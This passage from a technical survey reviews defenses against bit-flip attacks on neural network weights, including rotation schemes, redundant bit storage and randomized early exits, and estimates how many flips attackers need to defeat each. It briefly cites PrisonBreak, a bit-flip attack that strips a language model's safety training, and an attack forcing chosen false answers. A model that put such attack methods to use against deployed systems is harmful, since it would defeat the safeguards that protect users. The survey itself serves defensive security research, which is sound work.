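QuaRot's rotation did about as well as RoR on five of the eight models, although Ashkboos and colleagues designed it for storing weights and activations in 4 bits. An outlier forces all the activations that share its scale into coarse steps, so a model without outliers loses less accuracy when quantized.

The rotation uses a Hadamard matrix, in which every entry is +1 or −1 before scaling. The matrix spreads each channel equally across all channels, so an outlier among 4,096 channels shrinks by a factor of 64. The rotation also multiplies each channel by a random sign.

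Most of it costs nothing at run time, because a transformer's structure lets the designer merge it into the weights:

1. The normalization step before each block divides the activations by their length and then multiplies each channel by a learned scale. The designer first moves those scales into the neighboring weights.
2. What remains only divides by the length, which a rotation does not change. A rotation therefore passes through normalization intact.
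3. The designer multiplies the weights that produce the activations by Q and the weights that read them by Qᵀ. The activations between blocks are then always in rotated form, and the program never has to rotate them.
4. A few places inside each block still need a rotation at run time, equivalent to one and a half transforms per layer.

At 8 bits, this raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.50. Modifying the 70-billion-parameter version took five minutes on one GPU.

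The comparison suggests that most of RoR's protection comes from rotation in general. When Liu and Chen kept the same mixing plan but replaced their sorting step with random assignment of channels to depths, Llama-2-7B's perplexity after 100 flips was about 181,000 instead of 5.3. A partial rotation needs sorting because it works only if the outliers get the deep mixing. A Hadamard rotation mixes all channels deeply, so it needs no sorting.

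The reason RoR did better on the remaining, smaller models is less clear. QuaRot's Hadamard rotation spreads an outlier at least as widely as RoR does. On OPT-125M's 768 channels, it would shrink an outlier by a factor of 28, while RoR's repeated halving can use at most 512 channels and shrink it by a factor of 23. The 2^(−d/2) rule therefore predicts a small advantage for QuaRot, the opposite of the result. Either RoR's tuning of β or the usual variation between searches could be responsible.

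A model rotated for compression may already have much of this protection. However, Liu and Chen tested only 8-bit weights, and nobody appears to have measured this protection in the 4-bit models that QuaRot was built to produce.

### Rebuilding a known failure

An attacker who knows Q can work out how to reproduce a particular fault. In the two-channel example, changing the first original weight by 0.5 has the same effect as changing both stored weights by 0.354. With deep mixing, the attacker has to alter hundreds or thousands of stored weights. Liu and Chen counted the bit changes needed to rebuild their three one-flip failures:

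| Model | Undefended | FaR | QuaRot's rotation | RoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1 | 1 | 2,714 | 1,906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 12,341 | 6,133 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 6 | 12,264 | 12,197 |

FaR's results are consistent with its design. An attacker who knows the rewiring plan flips the same bit in every copy of a weight. On OPT-125M, the attack needed only one flip, presumably because FaR had not rewired the targeted weight.

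The changes under RoR affected 512, 2,048 and 4,095 weights. These numbers fit mixing depths of 9, 11 and 12, which would shrink the three outliers by factors of about 23, 45 and 64.

These counts measure how many flips it takes to rebuild one specified fault, not how many it takes to break a rotated model. The earlier version of the paper estimated that an attack would take more than 17,000 flips and called it physically impossible. The latest version withdraws that conclusion and does not claim that other attacks need as many flips. In the paper's own search, OPT-125M passed a perplexity of 100 in fewer than 100 flips. With lighter mixing (β at 0.30), 75 flips raised its perplexity to about 4,480, which is worse than the one-flip failure that would take 1,906 changes to rebuild.

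### Storage and speed

Liu and Chen measured the overhead on an NVIDIA H200 with four models, from OPT-125M to the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. A model processes the prompt during prefill, then generates output one token at a time during decoding.

| Method | Extra storage | Extra prefill time | Extra decoding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoR | 0.10% to 0.58% | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% |
| QuaRot's rotation | 0.02% to 0.10% | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% |
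| FaR | 1.4% | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |

The figures for QuaRot probably overstate its overhead. In this comparison, the program rotated the activations at run time for both methods, without the merging that removes most of QuaRot's overhead. Merging is harder with RoR because it requires many layers to share one rotation, while RoR uses a different rotation for each layer to match that layer's outliers.

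FaR's figures also need to be read with care. Nazari and colleagues measured at most 2.5% more inference time in their main tests, on much smaller models, and up to 9.3% more storage. They ran FaR as unoptimized Python code and warned that models with billions of parameters would need a faster version. Liu and Chen wrote their own GPU version, which may not be the best possible. *FaRAccel* (2025), which proposes a hardware accelerator for FaR, also describes its speed and memory overhead as non-negligible.

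### What the tests leave out

Every attack in *Rotated Robustness* could flip only the 8-bit weights of linear layers. A real attacker could also flip bits in the embeddings, the normalization parameters, the scale factors (which a published attack targets) and the data that describe the rotation.

RoR can't cover the normalization parameters because they multiply each channel separately, so rotating before the multiplication gives a different result from rotating after it. QuaRot avoids the problem by moving the learned scales into the linear weights, where its rotation protects them too.

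The rotation data are a new target for attackers. RoR stores an ordering, a sign and a mixing depth for every input channel of every protected layer. If a flip changes one entry in the ordering, the program mixes the wrong channel in that position on every token. If the outlier channel belonged there, the error could be as bad as the failures the rotation prevents. For Qwen2.5-7B, these data take up less than 7 megabytes of the 6-gigabyte model, so a defender could keep several copies or check them often.

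Rotation would not protect floating-point weights from bit flips either. Spreading an input over 4,096 channels divides the error by only 64, while a flip in the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight can multiply the weight by 2^128.

The tests also measured only general damage. *TFL* presents an attack that makes a language model give a chosen false answer to selected questions while its other answers stay mostly correct. It also describes PrisonBreak, an attack that disables a model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips. Either attack could succeed with little change in perplexity. Such attacks have to produce a specific change in the output, and the many mildly harmful bits that rotation creates may give them more ways to do it, but nobody has yet run them on a rotated model.

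## Redundancy and selective protection

Clipping and rotation limit the harm from a flipped bit but leave the bit wrong. Redundancy lets the program recover the correct value, usually by storing it more than once. Copying a whole network takes a lot of memory, so most of these defenses copy only the parts where errors do the most damage.

### Three copies and a vote

The simplest scheme stores every bit three times and uses the value that at least two copies share. If each copy flips independently with probability p, the vote goes wrong in two cases. Exactly two copies flip with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three flip with probability p³. The total is

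3p² − 2p³

If each stored bit flips independently with probability 0.001, a majority vote over three copies gets about 3 bits in a million wrong, 334 times fewer than a single copy. An 8-bit ResNet-18 with 93 million bits of weights would have about 93,000 wrong bits without voting and about 280 with it.

This result is of little use for predicting the effect of a deliberate attack. The formula contains p² because two random flips rarely hit copies of the same bit, but an attacker can aim the second flip at the second copy. The attack that ruined ResNet-18 with 13 flips would need 26, which is still well within a budget of 50 flips.

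Storing three copies makes attacks harder still when only some memory cells can flip. If a share q of cells can flip, the chance that at least two of a bit's three copies sit in such cells is again 3q² − 2q³. On the A6000 graphics card, roughly one bit in 75,000 can flip. A ResNet-18 stored once then has over a thousand flippable bits, while one stored three times has about a 5% chance of containing any bit whose vote the attacker can change. A seven-gigabyte language model would have about 30 such bits instead of 800,000 flippable ones. These estimates assume that weak cells are scattered at random and that the attacker can't influence where the copies are stored. An attacker who can line the copies up with weak cells needs only two flips per bit instead of one.

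Voting among three copies of the weights triples the memory they need, and the program has to vote each time it reads them. If it votes once and keeps the result, an attacker can flip bits in that result. Some systems also run the calculations three times, which guards against processor faults. *LM-Fix* (2025), which proposes a way to detect bit flips in language models, describes hardware that duplicates or triplicates components as impractical for large-scale deployment because of its area, power use and delay.

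### Tripling only the top bit

Tripling only the most significant bit of an 8-bit weight takes 10 bits, which adds 25% to memory, compared with 200% for tripling every bit. The next table applies the expected-error formula of Bacellar and colleagues to random flips at a bit error rate of 0.001.

| Bits tripled | Bits stored per weight | Expected squared error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100% |
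| Top bit | 10 | 25% |
| Top two bits | 12 | 6.5% |
| All eight | 24 | 0.3% |

If damage grows in proportion to the change in the weights, the last two rows protect against an attacker no better than the second. With three copies of the top bit, changing a weight by 128 steps takes two flips, or 64 steps per flip. Flipping the unprotected bit below it also changes the weight by 64 steps. Tripling all eight bits removes the second option but not the first, so the attacker can still get 64 steps per flip, even though each weight now needs sixteen extra bits instead of two.

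### Exponent bits and spare bits

In floating-point weights, the top exponent bit is the obvious one to protect. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) introduces MSET, which stores three copies of this bit without using more memory. It overwrites the two lowest mantissa bits with the extra copies and takes a majority vote before inference. In FP16, losing those two mantissa bits changes a weight by at most 0.3%.

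MSET was tested with random flips in two small image transformers, each with about 5.7 million weights. Without protection, accuracy dropped sharply even at a bit error rate of 10^−8. With MSET, the models still worked at 3 × 10^−5. In FP32, that rate flips about 5,450 bits, including about 170 top exponent bits, but the chance that the vote fails for even one weight in the model is about 1.5%. MSET beat standard error-correcting memory, which needs 7% to 12.5% more storage. However, an attacker can defeat MSET with two flips in the same weight.

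*Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents FlipGuard, which combines exponent-bit protection with fine-tuning that teaches the model to correct errors. FlipGuard reduced the text model BERT's accuracy loss on the SST-2 sentiment test by 9.27, presumably percentage points. For GPT-2, an early language model, it lowered perplexity under faults by 36.35 points. Both results concern hardware errors, not attacks. The extra storage such protection needs depends on how many exponent bits it covers. Storing three copies of all five exponent bits in FP16 would add ten bits to each 16-bit weight, while storing three copies of only the top one would add two.

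Some bits need no copy because their correct value is already known. Bacellar and colleagues cite Catalán et al. (2024) for exploiting this bit-level redundancy. *In-Memory Zero-Space Floating-Point-based CNN protection using non-significant and invariant bits* (Ruiz Garcia, Saiz-Adalid and colleagues, 2024) also builds its protection from bits that never vary or barely matter.

If all of a model's weights are smaller than 2, their top exponent bit is always 0, so the program can clear that bit after reading each weight. No flip can then raise a weight to 2 or more. This protects better against an attacker than voting among copies, which fails if the attacker corrupts most of the copies. It doesn't prevent smaller changes, though, including the in-range flips that Guo and colleagues used. *RangeGuard* uses its redundancy to record each value's numerical range and ignores flips within that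 range, so it also allows changes whose size depends on how narrow the ranges are.

Redundant codes can also fail if an attacker changes one valid codeword into another. DeepNcode, a 2024 defense, stores each weight as a longer codeword and maps a damaged codeword to the nearest valid one. Galil and colleagues bypassed this defense by flipping enough bits to produce the codeword for a weight of the opposite sign. They needed only to observe the decoded values, not to know the codebook.

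### Making every bit count equally

*MONO* (2024) removes the most significant bit by giving every bit position the same value. In a simple version, each of eight bits adds or subtracts an eighth of the largest weight, so any flip changes the weight by a quarter of the largest weight. In an ordinary 8-bit format, flipping the most significant bit changes the weight by slightly more than the largest weight. Eight equal bits are less precise, however, because they can represent only nine different values instead of 256.

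*MONO* reports better average error resilience than fixed-point numbers, even when those have triple redundancy and top-bit protection. The simple version of the format doesn't explain this result, because at low error rates its expected squared error is about 2.7 times smaller than that of plain 8-bit weights, whereas tripling the top bit makes the error four times smaller. The advantage may come from the training, from details of the format or from error rates so high that voting fails. Against an attacker who chooses single flips, the simple version does better than a tripled top bit, since the worst flip changes a weight by a quarter of the largest weight instead of half.

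In a poster on *MONO*, Eslami, Liu and colleagues measured a processing element that uses the format on a reconfigurable chip. It needed 455 logic blocks, compared with 617 for 8-bit fixed point. It was also about 5% faster and used 0.013 watts instead of 0.016.

### Finding the vulnerable parts

The most direct way to find vulnerable bits is fault injection, which involves flipping a bit, measuring the network's accuracy and then restoring it to its original value. This is far too slow to cover a whole network, since testing every bit of an 8-bit ResNet-18 at one second per test would take about three years.

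Gradients give a faster estimate. Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, score a whole channel at once. For each wrong class, they take the gap between its score and the winning score, and compute how fast the gap changes with each weight in the channel:

vulnerability = sum over wrong classes of (sum of squared rates of change) / (gap)²

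Suppose there is one wrong class, the gap is 4, and the channel has two weights with rates of 2 and 1. The channel's vulnerability is (2² + 1²)/4² = 0.31. If the gap were 1, the vulnerability would be 5, because a small error could then change the answer. However, gradients describe the effect of small changes, so this measure may be inaccurate for a flipped top bit, which changes a weight by a large amount.

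Galil and colleagues rank weights by size, using an argument from research on removing unneeded weights. If a weight changes by Δ, the loss changes by approximately

g·Δ + ½·H·Δ²

where g is the gradient and H is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. After training, g is close to zero. Flipping the sign of a weight w means Δ = −2w, so the loss rises by about 2Hw². If H is similar throughout a layer, the largest weights are the most dangerous. This argument fails for 8-bit integers, where a top-bit flip is equally large for every weight.

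A weight's position matters as well as its size. In the image classifier ShuffleNetV2, reversing the largest weight in the whole network removed 0.13% of its accuracy, while reversing the largest in the first ten layers removed 93.9%. The pattern differs in image transformers, where *What Makes Vision Transformers Robust Towards Bit-Flip Attack?* reports that the flips chosen by an attack concentrate in the classification layer and in the feedforward layers of the first and last few blocks. A defender therefore can't assume that a ranking rule from one architecture fits another.

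### Duplicating the worst channels

Once they have ranked the channels, Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues duplicate the most vulnerable ones and compare the outputs of each pair. Two copies can't outvote each other, so their method uses the normal range of each channel to decide:

1. If one value is outside the range, it uses the other.
2. If both are outside, it uses zero.
3. If both are inside but differ, it uses the smaller one, because networks tolerate small errors better.

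For channels without a duplicate, the method sets any out-of-range value to zero. It always duplicates the last layer, where an error directly affects a class score.

Researchers flipped random bits in three FP32 image classifiers. In the first tests, they left the unduplicated channels without range checks, and AlexNet was resilient at a bit error rate of 10^−4 only when every channel had a duplicate. Full duplication doubled memory use and made the networks up to 1.83 times slower. Full triplication with a vote was about as resilient as full duplication but tripled memory use.

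Range checks provided most of the protection. Without any duplicated channels, they kept the loss of accuracy below four points at high error rates and added at most 11.4% to the running time. Duplicating the worst 15% of channels as well reduced the remaining loss by 17% to 38%, or at most about 1.5 points of accuracy, and added another 6.7% to 12% to the running time.

Removing the least vulnerable channels can offset the memory and running time that the duplicates add. For AlexNet, this cut memory use by 81% and running time by 6% compared with the original network, while clean accuracy dropped only from 73.2% to 72.4%. The two VGG networks had less to remove, and their memory use fell by less than 4%.

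An attacker can exploit the third rule. If the correct output is 4 and a flip raises one copy's output to 9, the method still uses 4, but if the flip lowers it to 1, the method uses 1. An attacker who can do enough damage by lowering outputs therefore needs only one flip per channel, even though each channel is duplicated.

Köylü, Hamdioui and Taouil (2022) considered deliberate faults in *Smart Redundancy Schemes for ANNs Against Fault Attacks*. They report that two schemes that protect only the most vulnerable parts of a network performed about as well as full duplication, with much less overhead.

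### Protecting sign bits

Galil and colleagues used their ranking to choose which weights to protect, then ran progressive bit search with up to ten flips. The table shows the average share of accuracy each network lost.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (image transformer) | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
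| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

Protecting just 1% of the weights worked well on three of the four models Galil and colleagues tried, but MobileNet-V2 still lost nearly half of its accuracy, which contradicts their conclusion that this protection nullifies the attack on every model. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips, protecting a random 20% of the sign bits barely helped, so the benefit comes from choosing the right bits to protect.

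One proposal is to protect the sign bits of a selected 1% of weights with extra copies or an error-correcting code. In ResNet-18, that is about 100,000 weights. Two extra copies of each sign bit would take 25 kilobytes, and a list of which weights have copies would take about 300 kilobytes. Together they would add less than 3% to the size of the 8-bit model. An attacker could also target the list, since a flipped bit in an entry could make the program apply the majority vote among the copies to the wrong weight.

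### Using reliable memory

Some chips have a small amount of memory that is much less likely to flip. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, use 6 megabytes of it to protect calculations on a GPU. Running everything there would make a model over 1,000 times slower, because the program would constantly have to move data in and out. SAVE instead sorts the bits of each value into three kinds:

- **Robust bits** hardly affect the result. If a value of −9 is about to enter a ReLU, a flip that turns it into −2,304 makes no difference, because the output is zero either way.
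- **Ranging bits** are fixed by the value's possible range. Every FP32 number between 0.1405 and 0.4926 starts with the same eight bits, so a simple range check detects a flip in any of them.
- **Vulnerable bits** are all the rest. A flip there can silently change the result.

SAVE places the data blocks with the most vulnerable bits in reliable memory first. It checks the other blocks by testing whether values fall within an expected range, or by repeating part of the calculation on the CPU at lower precision. The weights stay in ordinary GPU memory. After each layer, SAVE copies them back and compares them with the originals in CPU memory while the GPU works on the next layer. If it finds a difference, it restarts from the damaged layer.

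Zheng and colleagues tested image classifiers and robot-control models with bit flips simulated from satellite data, not chosen by an attacker. Their method added about 8% to the running time, compared with a threefold increase for triple redundancy, and the models kept their accuracy with 4,000 flipped bits.

Comparing the weights should also detect bit flips chosen by an attacker in GPU memory, since the comparison doesn't depend on how a weight changed. But SAVE assumes that the original weights are safe, even though they sit in the kind of memory that Rowhammer attacks have targeted most. If an attacker flipped even one bit in an original, the restart would presumably load the wrong weight onto the GPU.

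### Wider networks and ensembles

The extra weights in a larger network don't act as backups, because training gives each channel a different function and nothing compares one channel with another. Widening an 8-bit ResNet-20 barely made it harder to break with bit flips, and Early Growth appears to help mainly because it widens networks that also have binary activations. Forget and Rewire does duplicate weights inside the network, but only selected ones.

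Galil and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and robustness in five families of image models. Ten sign flips removed 98% of the accuracy in EfficientNet-B4, 22% in the larger B5, 97% in B6 and 25% in B7, the largest.

Dividing a model into parallel parts doesn't contain the damage either. The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The two sign flips that reduced its accuracy to zero were in two different experts. In a related test with one exponent flip, the model produced gibberish from its first word, although only about 4% of tokens passed through the damaged expert. Galil and colleagues think the error spreads because later tokens use the corrupted activations of earlier ones.

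An ensemble, in which several separately trained networks vote on the answer, is closer to true redundancy. With three networks, an attacker has to break two and make both give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the vote ends in a three-way tie. If breaking each network takes 13 flips, breaking two would take 26, though this estimate is untested. Three copies of one network would require about as many flips and use similar memory and computation. The vote should count answers instead of averaging raw scores, because one damaged network with enormous scores could dominate an average. Bacellar and colleagues note that Sen et al. (2020) studied ensembles of networks with different precisions, but only against altered inputs.

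### The next most damaging bits

An attacker can corrupt a bit stored in three copies by flipping two of them, or can choose another bit. Tripling any set of bits, however well chosen, therefore at most doubles the number of flips an attack needs, and a language model that fails after one flip would fail after two. The near-zero losses in the table of protected sign bits require much stronger protection than triplication.

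Storing more copies of a bit can protect it, because an attacker must flip (n + 1)/2 of the n copies to change the majority vote. With 101 copies, changing one bit takes 51 flips, just over the usual attack budget. The copies take little storage if few bits are dangerous. OPT-125M has perhaps 180 bits that can each wreck the model alone, and 101 copies of each would take about 2.3 kilobytes. For the 100,000 sign bits in ResNet-18, the copies would add about 11% to the model's size.

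The attacker can also target unprotected weights, which is harder to prevent. With the 100 top-ranked weights of ResNet-18 protected, progressive bit search still removed 59% of its accuracy, so there were plenty of other damaging bits. With the top 1% of weights protected, the search found almost no damaging bits in three of the four networks. Galil and colleagues do not state whether the search took the protection into account. If it did, the remaining bits are much less dangerous, but otherwise it may have wasted flips on bits that could not change. The search also stopped at ten flips, whereas a defense should withstand 50.

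Language models offer attackers more alternative targets. In the first five blocks of Qwen3-4B, flipping the signs of the 30 largest weights removed only 2.3% of the model's accuracy, but 14 flips chosen from the whole model removed all of it. Protecting only the early blocks, which were the most vulnerable part of two other language models, would have left this one exposed. Protecting sign bits also leaves exponent bits exposed. Flipping one randomly chosen top exponent bit in the early blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B cut accuracy to 6%, which suggests that such bits are too common to protect one weight at a time. It makes more sense to clear or copy the top exponent bit of every weight.

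Ranking bits by their effect on overall accuracy is likely to miss the ones a targeted attack needs. Bai et al. found that their single-image attack, TA-LBF, needs roughly seven flips on an 8-bit ResNet-18 and lowers accuracy on other images by only 0.09 percentage points, so those bits would rank near the bottom. The attack uses only the last-layer weights for two classes, about 8,200 bits, but those bits change with the classes the attacker picks, so a defender would have to protect the whole layer, about 4% of the network's weights. Storing three copies of each weight's top bit in that layer would add only 1% to the model's size, but would raise the number of flips the attack needs to at most about 15.

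## Early exits and randomly chosen exits

The targeted attacks TBT and TA-LBF change only a network's last layer, and copying that layer's bits makes these attacks at most a few times harder. A multi-exit network instead relies on the last layer less often. It has small output heads, called internal classifiers, attached to several hidden layers, and for many inputs one of these gives the answer before the last layer runs.

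### Stopping at a confident answer

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, developed the early-exit design that later defenses build on. They added six internal classifiers to an ordinary image classifier, at the points where it had done about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. Each internal classifier shrinks the feature maps at its layer to at most 4 × 4 values and computes class scores from them. The original weights can stay frozen while the internal classifiers train, so the conversion is quick and the last layer's output doesn't change.

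The network converts each set of scores into probabilities and uses the largest as its confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, the network continues if the first internal classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, then stops and outputs "dog" if the second gives it 0.9. If no classifier reaches the threshold, the network returns the most confident answer from any of them.

Early exits were meant to save time. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images did not need the network's full depth, and exiting early could cut average computation by more than half without lowering accuracy.

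Early exits also weakened a backdoor that a malicious trainer had planted without flipping any bits. The attacked VGG-16 labeled 98% of images with a small white square as "dog". The fourth internal classifier still labeled 87% of these images correctly, but the sixth was correct on only 38% and the last layer on 12%. With a threshold of 0.8, most images exited before the backdoor took effect, and its success rate fell to 17%.

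Flipped bits in the last layer also can't affect an image that exits earlier. In tests by Wang and colleagues, fixed early exits cut TA-LBF's average success rate from 81% to 26%.

### Why fixed exits fail

If the exits and thresholds are fixed, a given image always leaves through the same exit. An attacker with a copy of the network can therefore find out which exits most images use. In Wang and colleagues' example, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 had 16 exits, including the last layer, and more than 75% of images left through three of them.

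To exploit this, the researchers changed the objectives of TBT and TA-LBF to cover every exit, so that the attacks could flip bits in all the output heads. TA-LBF's average success rate against fixed exits rose from 26% to 93%. On VGG-16, these adaptive attacks succeeded more often against fixed exits than against an undefended network in seven of eight comparisons, so fixed exits can make a network more vulnerable when the attacker knows about them.

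### Drawing exits at random

Aegis, the defense that Wang and colleagues propose, makes the exit unpredictable. The defender prepares the network in two steps:

1. Freeze the original network and attach an internal classifier to each chosen hidden layer. Each classifier has one convolution and one fully connected layer.
2. Make a copy of the network and damage it by repeatedly flipping the bits with the largest gradients. Run the training images through both the intact and the damaged network, and train the internal classifiers to give the right answer from either set of activations.

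Each query then takes two more steps:

3. Draw q exits at random from the full set, which includes the last layer.
4. Run the network and answer from the first drawn exit whose confidence exceeds the threshold. If none does, answer from the deepest one drawn.

The designers used q from 3 to 5 and thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95. They chose these settings using training data, aiming for high accuracy and an even spread of images across the exits. A smaller q makes the exit harder to predict but also raises the chance that none of the drawn exits is confident. On a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10, changing the threshold by 0.02 or q by 1 changed the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

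An adaptive attacker may know all of this except the random draw.

### The odds of drawing a corrupted exit

With 16 exits and q = 3, there are 560 equally likely draws. A single corrupted exit appears in 3/16 of them, or 19%. If four exits are corrupted, the chance that a query avoids them all is

(12/16) · (11/15) · (10/14) = 39%

The next table extends the calculation and divides a budget of 50 flips among the corrupted exits.

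| Corrupted exits | Queries that draw at least one | Flips available per exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 50 |
| 2 | 35% | 25 |
| 4 | 61% | 12 |
| 8 | 90% | 6 |
| 16 | 100% | 3 |

Random exits therefore protect a network only if each exit takes many bit flips to corrupt. TBT normally changes ten weights in an output head, or 160 weights across 16 exits, so 50 flips can reach fewer than a third of them. TA-LBF needs fewer flips: Bai et al. used an average of 5.6 to misclassify one image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. If each exit took that many, 50 flips would be enough for eight exits, and 90% of queries would draw at least one of those.

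Even when the draw includes a corrupted exit, a shallower exit in the same draw may answer first, so the attacker doesn't always get the intended output. How often this happens depends on the images. If they are so easy that every exit is confident, the shallowest drawn exit always answers, and the first four exits handle 61% of queries. If they are so hard that no exit is confident, the deepest drawn exit answers, and the last four handle 61%. If queries were spread evenly across the exits, any four would handle 25%.

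In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) observed this skew when they ran Aegis on the easy handwritten digits of MNIST. Images tended to leave at the early exits, especially in ResNet-32. An attacker who knows that a network handles easy images can concentrate on those exits, so a defender should measure how often realistic inputs leave at each exit before relying on the random draw.

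### Results with 50 flips

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-32 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, for eight combinations. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense | Fixed exits | Aegis | Aegis, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 38% | 17% | 36% |
| TA-LBF | 81% | 26% | 10% | 20% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adaptive TBT | – | 72% | 41% | 58% |
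| Adaptive TA-LBF | – | 93% | 31% | 61% |
| Adaptive ProFlip | – | 75% | 37% | 44% |

Aegis did much better than binary networks, which TA-LBF broke almost every time, and better than fixed exits against every adaptive attack. However, a success rate of 31% to 41% is still high for an attacker with a realistic budget, and the worst result was 61%, for TA-LBF against ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10.

Most of the improvement over fixed exits comes from choosing exits at random. Against adaptive ProFlip, this lowered the attack's average success rate from 75% to 46%, and training on damaged activations lowered it further to 37%.

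The researchers also raised the budget to 500 flips on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100. The success rates of the ordinary versions of TBT and TA-LBF stayed below 13%, but ProFlip's reached 58.3%. Against fixed exits, ProFlip came close to 100% after 200 to 300 flips. In the hardware test, the ten-flip TBT attack that usually worked on an undefended ResNet-32 succeeded 2.0% of the time with Aegis, though the attacker had not planned for the exits.

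### Stronger adaptive attacks

The results for adaptive attacks probably overstate the protection. On both Tiny-ImageNet networks, adaptive TA-LBF did slightly worse than the ordinary version, with a success rate of 16.2% against 20.1% on one network and 15.0% against 17.3% on the other. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the ordinary version, so the adaptive one was not the strongest attack available.

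A likely reason is that it tries to corrupt every exit at once, which leaves few of its 50 flips for each exit. A better attack would target the exits that answer most often relative to the number of flips needed to corrupt them. This should be easy for TA-LBF, which attacks one known image. The attacker can compute each exit's confidence on that image and use it to work out how often each exit will answer.

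In *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in tests that alter a network's inputs instead of its weights. They argue that attacking a fixed set of exits can make a defense look stronger than it is. Using a stricter evaluation, they measured 13.52% less robustness than earlier methods had.

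They also propose choosing the defender's strategy as a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither attacker nor defender can do better by changing only their own strategy. For bit flips, this suggests that choosing exits with equal probability is best only if all the exits are about equally hard to corrupt. If the shallow exits are easier to corrupt, the defender should use them less often. Nobody appears to have tried this against bit-flip attacks.

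Random exits also give an attacker more than one chance, because Aegis draws a new exit for each query. In an ordinary network, an image that fails to trigger the attack will fail every time. If an attack on Aegis works 40% of the time and success depends only on which exit is drawn, at least one of three attempts will succeed 78% of the time.

The defender can also run the network three times, choosing a new random exit each time, and take the majority answer. This would cut an attack's success rate from 17% to about 8%, but a 40% success rate would fall only to 35%. It would also triple the running time.

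Even without an attack, a network with randomly chosen exits can give different answers for the same image on different runs. This makes errors harder to reproduce and complicates testing, particularly where an operator has to explain an individual decision.

Response times may also help the attacker. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used response times to identify which exit a multi-exit network had taken, with over 99% accuracy. Timing could show an attacker how often the network uses each exit, though it can't reveal which exit will be randomly chosen next.

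The confidence thresholds need the same protection as stored activation bounds. If a bit flip makes a threshold very large, the network always uses the output of the deepest drawn exit, and if the flip makes it almost zero, the network always uses the shallowest. Either change would restore the skew that the designers tried to avoid.

### Layers that all exits share

The calculation of the odds assumes that the attacker corrupts individual exits. But all the exits use activations from the same network, so a flip in a hidden layer can affect every exit after it, and a flip in the first layer can affect them all, whichever ones the program picks.

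Wang and colleagues tested this by restricting adaptive ProFlip to the first three hidden layers. Its success rate rose in six of the eight cases, reaching 51.7% for VGG-16 on STL-10, up from 34.5%. They still call this attack ineffective, because each query leaves at a random exit and flips in shallow layers can't guarantee the attacker's chosen answer at later exits. They also say the attack is easy to detect because it lowered accuracy on clean images by 6 to 28 points. Detection depends on the operator checking accuracy regularly, and being detected doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to cause damage.

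Results against untargeted attacks are consistent with this weakness. Aegis multiplied the number of flips needed to reduce a network to random guessing by 2.0 to 38.4, but by less than 5 in six of the eight cases. With Aegis, ResNet-32 on STL-10 failed after 39 flips instead of 13, which is still within a budget of 50 flips.

Attacks on biases could be even harder to contain. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in the few arrays that the network keeps at high precision, such as its biases. A typical flip changed 54% of all activations by more than a tenth of their value, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit weight. They did not test multi-exit networks, but an exit is unlikely to be reliable if most of the activations it receives have been altered.

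Training on damaged activations is the only part of Aegis that addresses damage to shared layers. It lowered ProFlip's average success rate by seven points for the ordinary attack and nine for the adaptive one.

Saragih and colleagues compared this training with ordinary data augmentation, which trains the exits on rotated, shifted, blurred or partly erased images. They made three versions of each of four networks and attacked them all with ProFlip, using 50 flips:

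| Original network, and the data used to train it | Exits trained on damaged activations | Exits trained with augmentation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, MNIST | 22.4% | 11.5% | 34.9% |
| VGG-16, MNIST | 14.5% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 10.6% | 15.2% |

Augmentation did better than training on damaged activations every time, and it needs no simulated attack. In three of the four networks, training on damaged activations also made the exits less accurate on distorted images than exits with neither kind of training.

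This student project is limited because it trained and tested all the exits on MNIST and did not use adaptive attacks. MNIST has ten classes, so a success rate near 10% may mean that the backdoor did almost nothing, which leaves little room for one method to beat another. The result justifies comparing both kinds of training, but not dropping the original one.

A literature search found no other independent evaluation of Aegis. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025), which presents a defense that inserts dummy operations into a network, also lists success rates for Aegis, but they are identical to those in the original Aegis paper.

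### Accuracy, size and speed

Aegis lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training the exits was 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the original network, and the original weights did not change.

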